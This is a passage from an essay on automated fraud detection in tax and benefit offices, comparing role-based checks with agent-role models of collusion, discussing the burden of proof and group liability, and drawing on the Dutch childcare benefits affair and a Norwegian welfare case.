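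The method also relies on someone to think of the innocent explanations. If nobody includes rotten foundations among the factors, no scenario will contain them. Each added yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combinations, so twenty factors give 1,048,576 before any are deleted. Sileno and colleagues list an "explosion of explanations" among the method's disadvantages.

### Who has to produce the evidence

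A dispute must still be decided when the evidence leaves several explanations open. The burden of proof settles it by requiring one side to produce evidence for its claim. *Punishments, Rewards, and the Production of Evidence* (2014), by Alexander Boer, connects this burden with how an institution enforces its rules. A reward regime requires evidence of compliance, and a punishment regime requires evidence of non-compliance. Boer and Sileno explain that reward regimes assume most people don't comply, while punishment regimes assume most do.

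The difference matters when monitoring is incomplete. Boer and Sileno draw on Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's point that an unmonitored person counts as non-compliant in a reward system and compliant in a punishment system. Suppose 1,000 families meet the conditions for a benefit, but 50 have lost the receipts that would prove it. If the state pays only families with receipts, those 50 get nothing. If it pays everyone and fines families it can prove broke the conditions, none of the 50 pays a fine.

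In a closed-world program, a lost receipt counts against a family if the program is written to prove that the family complied, and in the family's favour if it is written to prove that the family broke a condition. The programmer who chooses which to prove therefore also decides who bears the burden of proof, perhaps without noticing.

The two detection methods supply different evidence for the steps that an office may want to take:

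| What the office wants to do | Evidence from a role-based check | Evidence from an agent-role model |
|---|---|---|
| Collect tax on a declared price | The declaration, and a missing or short payment | None needed |
| Collect tax on market value | The shortfall, once someone has proved the value | A reason to value these houses first |
| Penalise people for a swap | None, if each sale obeyed its norms | Two low prices, the ties and a lead to any agreement |
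| Refuse a relief that the claimant must justify | A missing certificate | A reason to ask for further documents |

For an ordinary underpayment, the role-based check can nearly meet the burden of proof by itself. A match with the model of a swap is only circumstantial evidence. In the earlier example with 20 real swaps, just over a quarter of the matches were genuine. Such a match can justify opening an inquiry, but a penalty would need further evidence, such as a letter that sets both prices.

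People are also poor judges of their own suspicions. Boer and Sileno cite research by Mercier and Sperber on confirmation bias, the tendency to collect or remember evidence selectively. People show this bias strongly when they argue for a claim, but they are good at refuting weak arguments when they argue against it. An investigator with a model of a swap will tend to look for the second cheap sale and may never ask about the foundations. X has a strong reason to mention them if the office tells him what it suspects and lets him reply.

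### Who answers for a scheme

If the office finds the letter and can prove the disguised swap, it must send its demands to the father, the daughter, the director and the employee. The agent-role model, however, has two players, the family and the firm.

Responsibility for the unpaid tax is easier to decide. If the law taxes market value, all four owe more tax, whether or not they knew about the scheme. That is hardly harsh on the daughter, who bought her house at half its value. But the employee may have signed a declaration because the director told him to, and gained nothing.

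A penalty for taking part raises the question of what each person knew. The model doesn't represent this because it treats the family as a single agent, but the prices provide some evidence. The father accepted €5 million less than his house was worth, which is hard to explain unless he expected something in return. The daughter got a bargain offer, which people accept without knowing why the price is low. Losing money on a sale is therefore better evidence of knowledge than gaining from one, although a seller can lose money by mistake.

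Boer and Sileno distinguish several powers within a collective agency, and an investigator could use three of them to sort the participants. Directive power turns a goal into action, operational power carries the action out, and enabling power makes it possible. In the swap, the father may have decided on the sales, the daughter may only have signed, and an adviser may have supplied the plan. Boer and Sileno use these distinctions to describe how institutions divide their work, so legislators and courts would still have to decide which kinds of involvement deserve a penalty.

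Role-based checking gives a more definite result when it finds a breach, but it identifies whoever occupies the role. If too little tax were paid on the daughter's purchase from the employee, it would identify those two but not the adviser, who neither bought nor sold anything.

A state could avoid sorting the participants by punishing the whole group. This would give relatives and colleagues a reason to stop one another, which might work for directors who can read the firm's accounts, but it can't influence a daughter who doesn't know there is anything to stop. It would also make each false match harm more people. If each of the 50 accidental rings in the earlier example involved four different people, an office that punished every match would penalise 200 people who hadn't taken part in any scheme.

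### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority administers benefits that cover part of a family's childcare costs. Between 2005 and 2019, it wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud and demanded their benefits back in full, often tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee presented its findings in the House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (17 December 2020).

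Some parents came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. DutchNews.nl's *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that the committee criticised Eric Wiebes, then the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, and said he knew about this "group-based approach" and its disproportionate consequences for parents. The ministry ran the system as a "mass process", and officials rarely looked at individual situations. The committee found that judges had also failed to protect individual citizens.

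Nationality was another ground for suspicion. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that the tax office had admitted singling out some 11,000 families for scrutiny because they were dual nationals. After the committee's findings, the government pledged at least €30,000 in compensation to each affected family.

Nothing in the reported findings suggests that the tax authority used agent-role models, so the affair doesn't test them. But it does show what can happen when an office treats a connection as proof of fraud. Parents may share an agency because it is near their homes, and an agency can commit fraud without telling its clients. If an agency falsified the records of 200 families and 40 of them knew, an office that accused every client would be wrong about 160 families.

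A careful agent-role model would need separate scripts for parents who colluded and parents whom the agency deceived. The office would then have to ask how the two groups' records differ. For example, a colluding parent might get part of the money back from the agency. If the office couldn't see a difference, it would have evidence against the agency but not against any particular parent.

A defender of agent-role models can reply that checks on individuals also lead to wrongful accusations, and the same affair supports this. From 2012, the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in documents incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the costs, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). The news agency AP quotes the committee's finding that "an administrative error without malicious intent"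 could trigger a fraud investigation. Officials can find such errors by checking one person's forms, without any theory about groups.

In Boer's terms, a benefit is a reward, so the state can reasonably ask parents for evidence that they qualify. But failure to produce it shows only that they haven't proved their claim. When the authority called such parents fraudsters, it applied the evidence rule of a reward regime to an accusation that belongs to a punishment regime. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that a later parliamentary inquiry found a wider pattern, in which stricter fraud laws led agencies to act more harshly against mistakes that were often innocent, while people struggling with forms had less access to help.

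The norm itself can be wrong, as it was in Norway. The country's welfare agency required people on certain sickness and care benefits to stay in Norway, although European rules allowed them to travel within the European Economic Area. Parliament, the administration and the courts had all misinterpreted those rules. By January 2020, the authorities were believed to have wrongly convicted at least 80 people of benefit fraud and wrongly demanded money from at least 2,400. A role-based checker using the agency's version of the norm would have reported them all as violators.

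There are no comparable figures to show which method accuses more innocent people, but these cases suggest that people need different means of defending themselves. A parent with a missing receipt can look for it or ask the bank for a copy. A parent under suspicion because of her agency has to show that she didn't know something, which is much harder. Documents couldn't have helped the Norwegians, because they really had travelled. They needed a way to challenge the norm. Slavkovik and colleagues leave such challenges to future work, and the Prolog rules for the swap include no step at which X can reply.
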